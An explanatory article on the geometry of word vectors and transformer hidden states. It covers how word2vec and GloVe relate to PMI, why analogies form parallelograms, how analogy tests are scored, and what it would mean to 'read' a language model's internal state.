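# Word Vectors and the Claim That a Language Model's Internal State Can Be Read

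## Word vectors, hidden states and the claim about reading them

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Computer programs learn these lists from large collections of text by tracking which words occur near each other, so words with similar uses end up with similar lists. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use lists of the same sort to produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. The model turns each piece of the text into a list of numbers and revises that list many times before it makes a prediction. A hidden state is the list for one piece of text at one stage of this process.

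Word vectors have a regular geometry, hidden states seem to have something like it, and fairly simple methods can extract facts about the text a model is processing from its hidden states. It is easy to go from these findings to the claim that people can now read a language model's internal state, or even its thoughts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method for turning hidden states into lists of words, describes its findings as a window through which to "read, dissect, and shape models' thinking". Whether the claim is right depends a good deal on what "read" and "internal state" mean, and the usual wording combines several different claims.

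### Vectors and the angle between them

A vector here is an ordered list of numbers. Real word vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose three words have the following shorter, invented ones.

cat = (2, 1, 0)
dog = (4, 3, 0)
car = (0, 1, 2)

To get the dot product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. For cat and dog this gives 2×4 + 1×3 + 0×0 = 11, and for cat and car it gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The dot product grows when two vectors agree, but it also grows when one of them is simply long: double every number in the dog vector and the 11 becomes 22, although the vector still points the same way. Cosine similarity takes length out of the comparison:

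cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cat and car each have length √5 and dog has length 5, so the cosine between cat and dog is about 0.98 and the cosine between cat and car is 0.2. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

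The dot product with a fixed vector also gives a single number that measures how far any other vector extends along the fixed one. If the hidden states for texts about boats differed from those for other texts by roughly the same vector each time, that vector would be a "direction" for boats, and its dot product with any hidden state would give that state a boat score. The simplest probes (small models that predict some property from hidden states) work this way, as does the last step of the language model itself.

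### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer might have to continue the text "The boat drifted towards the bank of the".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own row of numbers in a lookup table called the embedding matrix. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an online post about the structure of such tables, puts the vocabulary size at 50,000. If every word here is one token, the lookup yields eight vectors. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same one the model would look up for a sentence about loans.

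Each of the eight vectors then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two updates per layer. The attention block moves information between positions. At the position of "bank", each of its parts (the "heads") computes a weight for every token up to and including "bank", multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the vector for "bank". If "boat" gets a large weight, something about boats enters the vector for "bank". The feed-forward block works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds what comes out to the vector it started from. For one position, leaving aside a rescaling step before each block, layer l does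 this:

x_mid = x_(l−1) + Attention(states at this and earlier positions)
x_l = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Both blocks only add to the running vector, so at each position it equals the original row from the lookup table plus every update so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. This is part of why researchers expected hidden states to be readable. A sum of vectors is much easier to analyze than an arbitrary combination of nonlinear functions, though the updates themselves are still nonlinear.

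Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. The eight tokens about the boat would therefore produce 256 hidden states, or just over a million numbers.

Information flows only forward through the text, so the hidden state at "boat" cannot depend on the later word "bank", and only the last hidden state can depend on the whole text. The model makes its prediction from that last hidden state, using a second table, the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the last hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, if the last hidden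 state is (1, 2, 0) and the vectors for "river", "canal" and "loan" are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2), the scores are 3, 1 and 0. If these were the only tokens, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent.

### Three things called embeddings

The literature uses "embedding" for at least three of the objects above, and a good deal of confusion about reading models starts there.

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, the same in every sentence. The vectors of the 2013 system word2vec are static, and so are the rows of a language model's embedding matrix. A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one occurrence of a token in one text, at one layer. People often call this an embedding too, but Elhage and colleagues advise against it because they believe the residual stream at a position often holds information about other tokens. An output word vector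 is a token's entry in the unembedding matrix. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes how the model multiplies this vector by the last hidden state to score that token as the next one.

The unembedding matrix should not simply undo the embedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues show why with a transformer that has no layers. This model can only look up the current token and score the next one, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which. The input vector for "Barack" should therefore produce a high score with the output vector for "Obama", but not a particularly high score with the output vector for "Barack".

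A static vector cannot hold a momentary state. The row for "bank" may reflect that banks go with rivers and loans in general, but it is the same before and after the boat arrives, so it cannot contain anything about this boat. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much hidden states depart from static vectors in three models of the time, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He collected the hidden states of the same word across many sentences and computed how much of their variance a single fixed direction could account for, which gives an upper limit on how well one static vector could replace them. After he corrected for a bias described below, the share was less than 5 percent on average in every layer of all three models. Multiple word senses do not explain this, since words like "the" and "of" were among those that varied most. The models are old,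 and the figure concerns only variance, so it does not mean that a hidden state no longer carries information about which word it belongs to.

The bias can make cosine similarity misleading. Ethayarajh found that hidden states occupy a narrow cone, so narrow in the last layer of GPT-2 that two random words have a cosine close to 1. If random pairs average 0.99, two hidden states with a cosine of 0.95 are unusually different. He corrected for this by subtracting the average for random pairs. Raw cosines are hard to trust without some such baseline.

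### Four meanings of "internal state"

In the plainest sense, a model's internal state is the million or so numbers it computes while processing a text. Anyone who has the model's weights can run the text through it and print these numbers. Nobody disputes that the state is readable in this sense, but people learn little from the printout.

In a second sense, the claim is that a hidden state contains information about the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, two different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position. The proof relies on hidden states varying smoothly with the model's weights, so that for any two different texts, the weights that would give both the same state form a set of zero volume. Random initial weights almost surely fall outside that set,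 and ordinary training does not move them into it. The result has exceptions, since coarse rounding of the numbers can make two states identical, but billions of comparisons on six models turned up no identical states.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give a procedure for recovering the text from the hidden states of one layer. It tries each token in the vocabulary in the first position until the computed state matches the observed one, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. This requires the states at all positions. The last state alone identifies the text in principle, but finding an efficient way to recover the text from it remains an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the difficulty as computational, since only one answer is correct.

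This result mostly shows how little the presence of information proves. If a hidden state identifies the text exactly, then it contains information about every property of the text, including how many vowels it has. The theorem holds even for a network with random weights, before it has learned anything. So "the state contains information about X" is almost trivially true for any X that the text determines. The form of the information matters, and so does what the network does with it next.

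A third sense is a model of the situation that the text describes. After reading "Ana put the key in the drawer, then moved it to her coat", a reader knows that the key is in the coat. A hidden state could preserve every word of that sentence without representing the key's current location in a form that later layers can use. Whether language models build such representations is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer than whether the hidden state preserves the words.

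The last sense is an attitude, such as belief. A model that processes "Tom thinks the boat has sunk" may well represent the sinking, but as something Tom thinks. Believing that the boat has sunk means taking it as true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a model's internal states represent things, then asks whether any of them are beliefs, which are defective when false in a way that other representations need not be. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) instead adopts a definition close to that of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently gives answers to that effect when asked. On that definition, one can establish a model's beliefs without reading its hidden states.

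### From the thought vector to a chain of claims

Researchers hoped to find thoughts in vectors before the transformer existed. In 1985 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used a tiny language model to turn words into patterns of features that could predict the next word, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. By the 2010s he was extending the idea to whole sentences. In a 2015 speech to the Royal Society, quoted in BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019), he spoke of converting a sentence into a vector that captures its meaning. In *Skip-Thought Vectors* (2015), Kiros, Zhu and colleagues trained a network to do roughly this by having it reconstruct the sentences around a given one.

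Hinton called such an object a "thought vector". In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he explains it through translation. A network converts a sentence into a pattern of activity that belongs to no particular language, then converts that pattern into a sentence in the target language. In the *Geoffrey Hinton interview* recorded for a DeepLearning.AI course, he goes further and says that a thought is simply a big vector of neural activity that causes other such vectors. He also insists that it is nothing like a string of words. People who now translate hidden states into words tend not to mention this. If Hinton is right, a list of words read off a hidden state is at best a set of labels for it.

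Neither the slogan nor its modern versions are a single claim. Spelled out, the argument from word vectors to readable thoughts goes something like this:

1. Word vectors have a regular structure.
2. Concepts in hidden states are directions too.
3. Facts about the current text are decodable from hidden states.
4. The model uses those facts.
5. The model can verbalize them, that is, put them into words if the occasion arises.
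6. They amount to beliefs.

Each of these needs its own evidence. Regular structure in a static table establishes nothing about hidden states, and that structure is weaker than one might expect even in a language model's own embedding matrix. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that the average difference between the vectors of countries and their capitals explains 18.58 percent of the variance for countries left out of the average. A random vector explains 0.25 percent, so the pattern is real, but the post puts the ideal near 100 percent. Showing that a concept is a direction in hidden states requires a vector that keeps working across different texts, and showing that a fact is decodable requires a probe that recovers it from texts outside the probe's training data.

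Recovering information from a vector doesn't show that the model uses it, and the same post has a small example. A simple regression recovers the number of characters in a token very accurately from the token's row in the embedding matrix, and a model that has to break lines at a fixed width would seem to need that number. Yet when a commenter removed the token-length direction from the small model Pythia-70m, its prediction of line breaks hardly changed. The post's author replied that the same kind of edit mattered a lot in another model, and both wondered whether there might be several such directions. These informal tests don't settle whether models use token length, but they show why a successful regression leaves that question open. Only an intervention, an edit to the model's internal vectors made to see what changes in the output, could have raised the doubt.

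A model can also use a representation that it can't readily put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that most of what its models represent lies outside the part they could readily verbalize. When the researchers suppress the verbalizable part, the models still write fluently but do worse at complex reasoning. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matter, and use. It argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient alone, so a direction that separates true sentences from false ones would still have to meet the other criteria.

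## Why word vectors have a regular geometry

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn word vectors only from how often words occur near each other, without a dictionary or list of analogies. Yet subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a vector closest to the one for "queen". Several groups have tried to explain this. They disagree about which assumptions are realistic, but they all trace the effect to these co-occurrence counts.

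### Training on pairs of words

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec in 2013. Its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, moves through a corpus (a large collection of text) one word at a time and pairs each word with its neighbours up to a fixed distance on either side. With a distance of two, "the old king left his throne" gives four pairs for "king": (king, the), (king, old), (king, left) and (king, his). Every word has two vectors, a word vector w used when it is the centre word and a context vector c used when it is a neighbour.

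Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, set out the training objective. For any pair, the model computes a probability that the pair came from the corpus and not from a random draw:

P(real pair) = σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

For each real pair the program also draws k random context words c′, and it then adjusts the vectors slightly so as to increase

log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · c′)

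where the sum runs over the k random words. The first term grows as the dot product for the real pair grows, and the others grow as the dot products for the random pairs fall. "King" and "monarch" have many neighbours in common, so both need large dot products with the same context vectors, which should make their own vectors similar. Levy and Goldberg remark that they know of no formal proof of that last step. After training, most users keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

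GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues published in 2014, does the counting first. If X is the number of times two words occur near each other in the whole corpus, GloVe looks for the vectors that minimize the following cost, as Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives it:

Σ f(X) × (w · c + b_w + b_c − log X)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. The two b terms are single numbers, one for each word, that can account for how common the word is overall. This leaves the dot product to fit how much more or less often the two words occur together than their overall frequencies would predict. The function f gives full weight to pairs that occur together at least 100 times and less weight to rarer pairs, because small counts are unreliable. A pair that occurs together once gets about 3 percent of full weight.

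### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, with "king" as the middle word in 1,000 of them and "throne" as the neighbour in 500. By chance, the two would occur together in 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 pairs. If they actually occur together in 4, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. A PMI of 0 means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

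In 2014 Levy and Goldberg proved that word2vec approximates a table of these scores, although nothing in its objective mentions PMI. The proof is short. Take one word and one context word, write x for their dot product, and collect every part of the objective that involves this pair:

#(w,c) × log σ(x) + k × E × log σ(−x)

Here #(w,c) is the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, and E is the number of times chance would produce it (0.5 in the example above). The pair turns up among the random draws about k × E times in total. The expression is at its highest where its derivative is zero, which means where

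#(w,c) × σ(−x) = k × E × σ(x)

Because σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, it follows that e^x = #(w,c) / (k × E). Taking logarithms gives the result:

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5, the best dot product for "king" and "throne" is 2.08 − 1.61, or about 0.47. So a program that only sorts real pairs from random ones ends up finding two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce a large table of PMI scores, which is called factorizing the table.

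The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table. Real word vectors are far too short for that. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 entries, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells, but they trained vectors of only 100 to 1,000 numbers. With k = 1, the trained objective missed its theoretical optimum by 31.4 percent at 100 numbers per word and by 7.4 percent at 1,000. The vectors can't fit every cell, so training fits the common pairs best, where errors add the most to the loss. The formula therefore describes the optimum of word2vec's objective better than it describes the trained vectors.

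### The parallelogram rule

The parallelogram rule is a method for answering questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" It computes king − man + woman and picks the word whose vector is nearest the result, usually excluding the three words in the question. The rule gets its name because the four points form a parallelogram if the step from "man" to "king" equals the step from "woman" to "queen".

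Using the association scores themselves as vectors helps show why the rule might work. The scores below are invented and cover only three context words.

| | throne | he | she |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| man | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| woman | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| queen | 2 | −1 | 1 |

King minus man is (2, 0, 0). Adding woman gives (2, −1, 1), which is exactly queen.

Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen" because each row is a sum of parts. Being royal contributes (2, 0, 0), being male contributes (0, 1, −1) and being female contributes (0, −1, 1). Subtracting "man" removes the male part, and adding "woman" adds the female part. The parts multiply in the counts, but they add in the scores because the scores are logarithms. A score of 2 for "throne" means that royal words appear with "throne" e², or about 7.4, times as often as chance predicts, whatever their gender.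 The rule would fail if royalty and gender interacted. For example, if people wrote more about kings on thrones than about queens on them, and "king" scored 3 with "throne" instead of 2, the result would be (3, −1, 1) instead of the (2, −1, 1) for "queen".

Pennington and colleagues had the same idea in terms of ratios. For every context word c, they conjectured, an analogy requires

P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ≈ P(c | man) / P(c | woman)

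As Lee explains, both ratios are close to 1 for neutral context words such as "sleep" or "food", and both move away from 1 for words such as "he" or "dress". Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, prove that when word2vec vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, the ratios are equal for every context word c exactly when the four word vectors form a perfect parallelogram. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences of PMI scores, which are also differences of dot products because the constant log k cancels. If the ratios are equal for every c, then every context vector has a dot product of zero with (king − queen) − (man − woman). When the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector has that property, so king − queen equals man − woman and the four vectors form a parallelogram.

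This algebra does not explain why the ratios in ordinary text are even roughly equal, or why the pattern remains in vectors too short to reproduce the table.

### Where the explanations differ

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues answered with a latent-variable model of how text is generated. In it, a hidden "discourse" vector wanders through space as the text goes on, and at each moment the most likely words are those whose vectors point the same way. Lee, whose thesis Arora supervised, gives the main consequence. Up to constants and a small error, the log probability of seeing two words together, with vectors v and v′, is proportional to ‖v + v′‖², and the log probability of seeing the first word alone is proportional to ‖v‖². Subtracting the two single-word terms from the joint one leaves 2(v · v′), so PMI is proportional to a dot product even when the vectors have few dimensions. The model makes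 the strong assumption that word vectors spread out about evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that measurements of word2vec vectors have generally found otherwise.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, do without any such assumption about the shape of the space. They start from paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if the same neighbours are likely around the word as around the whole set together, as might hold for "king" and the set {man, royal}. An analogy then says that one pair of words paraphrases another: the neighbours of "man" and "queen" together resemble the neighbours of "woman" and "king" together. From this they derive an exact equation between rows of PMI scores:

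queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

For each context word c, the paraphrase error is log [P(c | queen, man) / P(c | king, woman)]. The dependence error arises because words such as "king" and "woman" don't occur independently of each other. The two pairs contribute matching terms with opposite signs to the dependence error, so most of it can cancel. In text8, a small Wikipedia corpus, the total error was smallest for "queen", as expected.

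This account is more careful about what can go wrong, but it has gaps. Allen and Hospedales assume without proof that compressing PMI rows into word2vec's short vectors preserves their sums. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the paper offers no systematic evidence that the mapping holds in practice. The account also doesn't explain why "man" and "queen" should paraphrase "woman" and "king".

Ethayarajh and colleagues look instead for a condition that anyone can check by counting. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI (csPMI) of two words as PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) and show that, under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as csPMI increases. Since opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal length, an exact analogy requires (king, queen) to have the same csPMI as (man, woman), and (king, man) the same as (queen, woman). Allen and Hospedales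 pointed out that equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The revised proof also requires the four word vectors to lie in one plane.

The assumptions are demanding. The vectors must reproduce the PMI table exactly, the context vectors must be scaled copies of the word vectors, and every word in the analogy must be equally likely to appear near itself. The evidence is mixed. The correlation between distance and the predicted quantity was only about 0.5. Across 14 types of analogy, the rule was less accurate where the quantity varied more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. At the extremes, the rule solved 95.4 percent of analogies between common countries and their capitals, which co-occur a median of 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia, and 9.2 percent of analogies between countries and their currencies, which co-occur a median of 19 times. But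 rare pairs also have noisier counts, so a shortage of data could explain much of that difference.

### Attributes, and analogies without their pairs

The account closest to the table of invented scores is the one in Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. It treats each word as a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, feminine or masculine, noun or adjective. Each attribute changes the odds of meeting other words by its own factor, independently of the rest, so that

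PMI(i, j) = Σ (contribution of attribute k, given its value in word i and in word j)

With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, so the PMI table has 65,536 cells. Like any symmetric table, it can be written as a sum of patterns. Each pattern (an eigenvector) gives every word one number and has a strength (its eigenvalue). The best word vectors of a given length are built from the strongest patterns. Here at most nine patterns have nonzero strength, roughly one for each attribute and one constant. A word's vector is therefore a fixed starting point plus a fixed step for each attribute the word has, so every analogy among attributes forms an exact parallelogram.

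Korchinski and colleagues use the model to explain several earlier observations. The strongest patterns in real co-occurrence tables already separate words by meaning, as expected if each attribute produces its own strong pattern. Analogies get more accurate as the vectors gain dimensions, then level off once every attribute's pattern is included. Logarithms of the co-occurrence ratios work better than the ratios themselves, because attributes multiply in the ratios and create extra patterns for combinations of attributes. The model also fits the uneven strengths of the patterns in real tables. Korchinski and colleagues argue that Arora's evenly spread vectors would make the main patterns equally strong.

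The fourth observation comes from Chiang and colleagues, who in 2020 removed from a corpus the sentences that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" and found that the analogies still worked. The example above doesn't need such sentences either, because none of its invented scores measures how often "king" appears with "queen"; the two rows come entirely from "throne", "he" and "she". In the eight-attribute model, each word has exactly one partner that differs only in gender, so removing those pairs changes 256 of the 65,536 cells. This change has a size of about 16, while the pattern strengths are on the order of 256, and the gap widens as the number of attributes grows.

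Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on Wikipedia, using the 19,544 analogy questions that Mikolov's group had compiled. For each family of analogies, they set the co-occurrence scores of all its word pairs to zero. Accuracy hardly dropped, though with very long vectors the added noise eventually made the analogies fail. This is evidence against the idea that a program learns the relation between "king" and "queen" from sentences that mention both. The independence assumption is an idealization, since words like "bank" have several sets of attributes at once and some attributes only make sense for words that already have others. But the model still holds when random noise is added or most of its vocabulary is removed, and it explains with a single assumption about text why removing the pairs' scores has so little effect.

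### Circles, maps and chords

The vectors for the months of the year form a circle, which yes-or-no attributes can't describe. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from a symmetry in the co-occurrence counts. How strongly two months co-occur depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and February co-occur about as much as November and December do.

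Vectors spaced evenly around a circle have this symmetry. If month number m has the vector (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), the dot product of months m and n is cos(30° × (m − n)), which depends only on the gap between them. It is 1 for a month with itself, about 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months a quarter of a year apart and −1 for opposite months. Real co-occurrence doesn't fall off exactly like a cosine, but Fourier analysis can express any fall-off that repeats every year as a sum of cosines that cycle once a year, twice a year and so on. Each cosine with a positive weight adds a circle in its own two dimensions. The once-a-year cosine has the largest weight, so the two main dimensions show a plain circle and the others add smaller, faster cycles.

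The same mathematics predicts other shapes for other symmetries. Years don't wrap around, so historical years form an open, rippled curve. If the co-occurrence of two US states depends on the distance between them, the main dimensions of their vectors vary slowly across the map, which makes locations easy to recover from the vectors. Karkada and colleagues find that these predictions agree well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the hidden states of large language models.

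After researchers deleted every co-occurrence between two months from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table of 25,000 words, vectors of 1,000 numbers still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They left out "May", which is also a verb. The information about order comes from the rest of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". A handful of such seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not help.

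*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from shifts along a calendar or a map to any group of symmetries. In text8, the calendar gap between months alone accounts for 87 percent of the variation in their association scores. The predicted circles match the actual vectors with an average cosine of 0.96. Some of that agreement arises because the comparison first rotates the prediction to best fit the actual vectors, but the same procedure with shuffled month names gives only 0.35.

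The most telling example from Storan and colleagues uses chords instead of words. They took about 24,000 chords from 371 Bach chorales and counted which chords occur near each other. Music theorists have long known that two operations connect the 24 major and minor triads: transposition, which moves every note by the same interval, and inversion, which turns a chord upside down and swaps major for minor. The counts are fairly symmetric under both operations. Averaging them over all chord pairs that the operations treat as equivalent preserves 82 percent of the variation. The theory then predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and the chord vectors match this with a cosine of 0.98. The known "circle of fifths" emerges from the counts. A third test, on the positions of stars and other objects in the sky, used four old astronomy books as the corpus and gave a much weaker match,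 with a cosine of 0.55. However, Storan and colleagues calculate that even a perfect sphere would score about that low with so little text.

### A summary of counts

All of these derivations get a geometry from a table of co-occurrence counts, and no step requires understanding the words. Two corpora with the same counts have the same PMI table, even if their sentences are very different. For example, if the window covers the whole sentence, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contribute the same pairs. Levy and Goldberg got usable vectors without a neural network by applying a standard matrix decomposition to the PMI table. These vectors did as well as word2vec on word similarity, though worse on analogies.

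The parallelogram for "king" and "queen" reflects how people write about royalty and gender, and the circle of months reflects how they write about the year. The vectors carry information about the world because the writers knew about kings and seasons. But the regular shape is no reason to think that the program that produced the vectors can reason or understands what a king is. The same is true when the shape appears inside a large language model. The model may well do more with a circle of months than word2vec can, but the circle alone is what one would expect from the statistics of its training text.

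The theory is also limited to static vectors, which matters for reading hidden states. When Karkada and colleagues give a language model a prompt whose context makes clear that "May" is a month, the hidden states for the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. A fixed table of counts can't explain that change, and they leave it as an open problem.

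## What can be recovered from word vectors alone

Researchers have used fixed word vectors to complete analogies, estimate how large or dangerous people think things are, and place cities roughly on a map. The analogies are the best-known result, but they are weaker evidence than they look because of how researchers usually score them.

### How researchers score analogies

Mikolov's analogy questions cover 14 categories, from capitals and currencies to plurals and verb forms. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) covers 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite an accuracy for GloVe of 75 percent on one analogy test and below 30 percent on BATS. The mix of relations probably explains much of the gap. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) break down GloVe's BATS results by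 type of relation. Its accuracy is 64.5 percent on inflections such as plurals, 28.1 percent on encyclopedic facts such as capitals, 16.7 percent on words formed with prefixes or suffixes, and 8 percent on relations such as synonyms and antonyms.

The usual rule that none of the three words in the question can be the answer matters too, as an invented example shows.

king = (3, 1)
man = (1, 1)
woman = (1, 0.5)
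queen = (2.6, 0)

Here king − man + woman is (3, 0.5). Its cosine similarity is 0.988 with "king" and 0.986 with "queen", so "king" is the nearest word, and "queen" is nearest only if "king" is excluded.

Real word vectors behave this way most of the time. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed every word as an answer and found that the nearest word to the result was the starting word (the "king" in king + woman − man) in 93 percent of cases and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5 percent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran Mikolov's questions on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Accuracy was 74 percent with the question words excluded and 21 percent with them allowed.

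Linzen grants that a person would never answer "king" either, but points out that building the exclusion into the solver makes its success weaker evidence about the geometry. He therefore tried alternatives to adding the offset (the difference between the vectors of two related words). Taking the nearest neighbour of the starting word solved 70 percent of the plurals, and subtracting the offset solved 45 percent. These methods can work because "bananas" is already the closest word to "banana". Over all categories, adding the offset solved about 60 percent and taking the nearest neighbour solved 24 percent, so the offset does contribute something.

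Linzen also reversed the questions, which shouldn't matter if the offsets are consistent. Accuracy on US cities and their states fell from 69 to 17 percent, perhaps because many cities share a state. But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90 to 53 percent, even though each of those countries has only one capital. Rogers et al. (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, likewise find that the offset method depends on how similar the words already are, and they reject it both as a benchmark and as a model of how vectors represent relations.

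The exclusion rule also produced some famous examples of bias. When Nissim and colleagues excluded the question words, they got "homemaker" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" and "nurse" for "he is to doctor as she is to what?" Allowing those words changed the answers to "computer programmer" and "doctor". They argue that a program can't be faulted for failing to return "doctor" when its code excludes that answer, though they don't doubt that word vectors contain human biases.

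### Offsets that are regular anyway

The offsets may still be regular. In the invented example, the step from "man" to "woman" is (0, −0.5) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (−0.4, −1). The cosine between these steps is 0.93, so they point in nearly the same direction. "Queen" is not the closest match because the first step is less than half as long as the second.

Fournier and colleagues separate the two issues by splitting the analogy score into parts. Write b for the starting word, b* for the expected answer, o_a for the offset from the other pair and o_b for the offset from b to b*. Leaving aside the division by lengths, the score is

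(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

For "king" and "queen" this comes to 7.8 + 0.5 − 0.5. The 7.8 measures how similar the two words are, and only the first 0.5 measures whether the offsets agree. The last term is the same for every candidate answer. On BATS, Fournier and colleagues found that the similarity term was large and the offset term was almost always smaller, though always positive.

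The same algebra explains why the starting word usually wins. If all vectors have length 1, the expected answer beats the starting word only when

o_a · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The squared length of o_b is 2 × (1 − cos(b, b*)), so if the two offsets are equally long, the condition is that the cosine between them exceeds 0.5. Fournier and colleagues report that offsets in real word vectors do have similar lengths, so the problem is that their directions differ. The average cosine between word2vec offsets for the same relation was about 0.3 for inflections and lower for all other relations.

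A cosine of 0.3 is well above the average of 0 for random pairs of words, but part of it may arise because the two kinds of word in a relation lie in different regions of the space. If country names are in one region and capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the step from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the answers within each relation and compared the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones. It is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference and 1 if the true offsets are always more parallel.

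| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average offset cosine | Same, after shuffling | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Prefixes and suffixes | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic facts | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Synonyms, antonyms and the like | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

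So the offsets for inflections are regular even though the literal analogy test nearly always fails on them. The offsets for encyclopedic facts seem much less regular. Shuffling the pairs lowers their average cosine only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of the parallelism comes from the two regions of the vector space and very little from the link between a particular country and its capital. Accuracy on these facts doesn't fall when the question words are allowed as answers, perhaps because in some BATS questions a question word is the right answer. These figures are averages over several relations, and capitals may well do better than, say, animal sounds, but they are a reason not to treat the country-capital parallelogram as typical of how vectors store facts. The embedding matrix of GPT-2, an early transformer, scores 0.651 for inflections and only 0.513 for encyclopedic facts, barely above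 chance.

### Lines between opposites

A fact can be recovered from word vectors even if it isn't a shared offset between pairs of words. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives a direction, and the dot product of any other word's vector with that direction is the word's size score. In the invented example below, large − small is (2, 1) and dangerous − safe is (−1, 2).

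| Word | Vector | Size score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| snake | (1, 3) | 5 | 5 |
| horse | (4, 2) | 10 | 0 |

The horse ranks first for size and last for danger. A single similarity score between "horse" and "snake" couldn't represent both facts, but two directions in the same vector space can.

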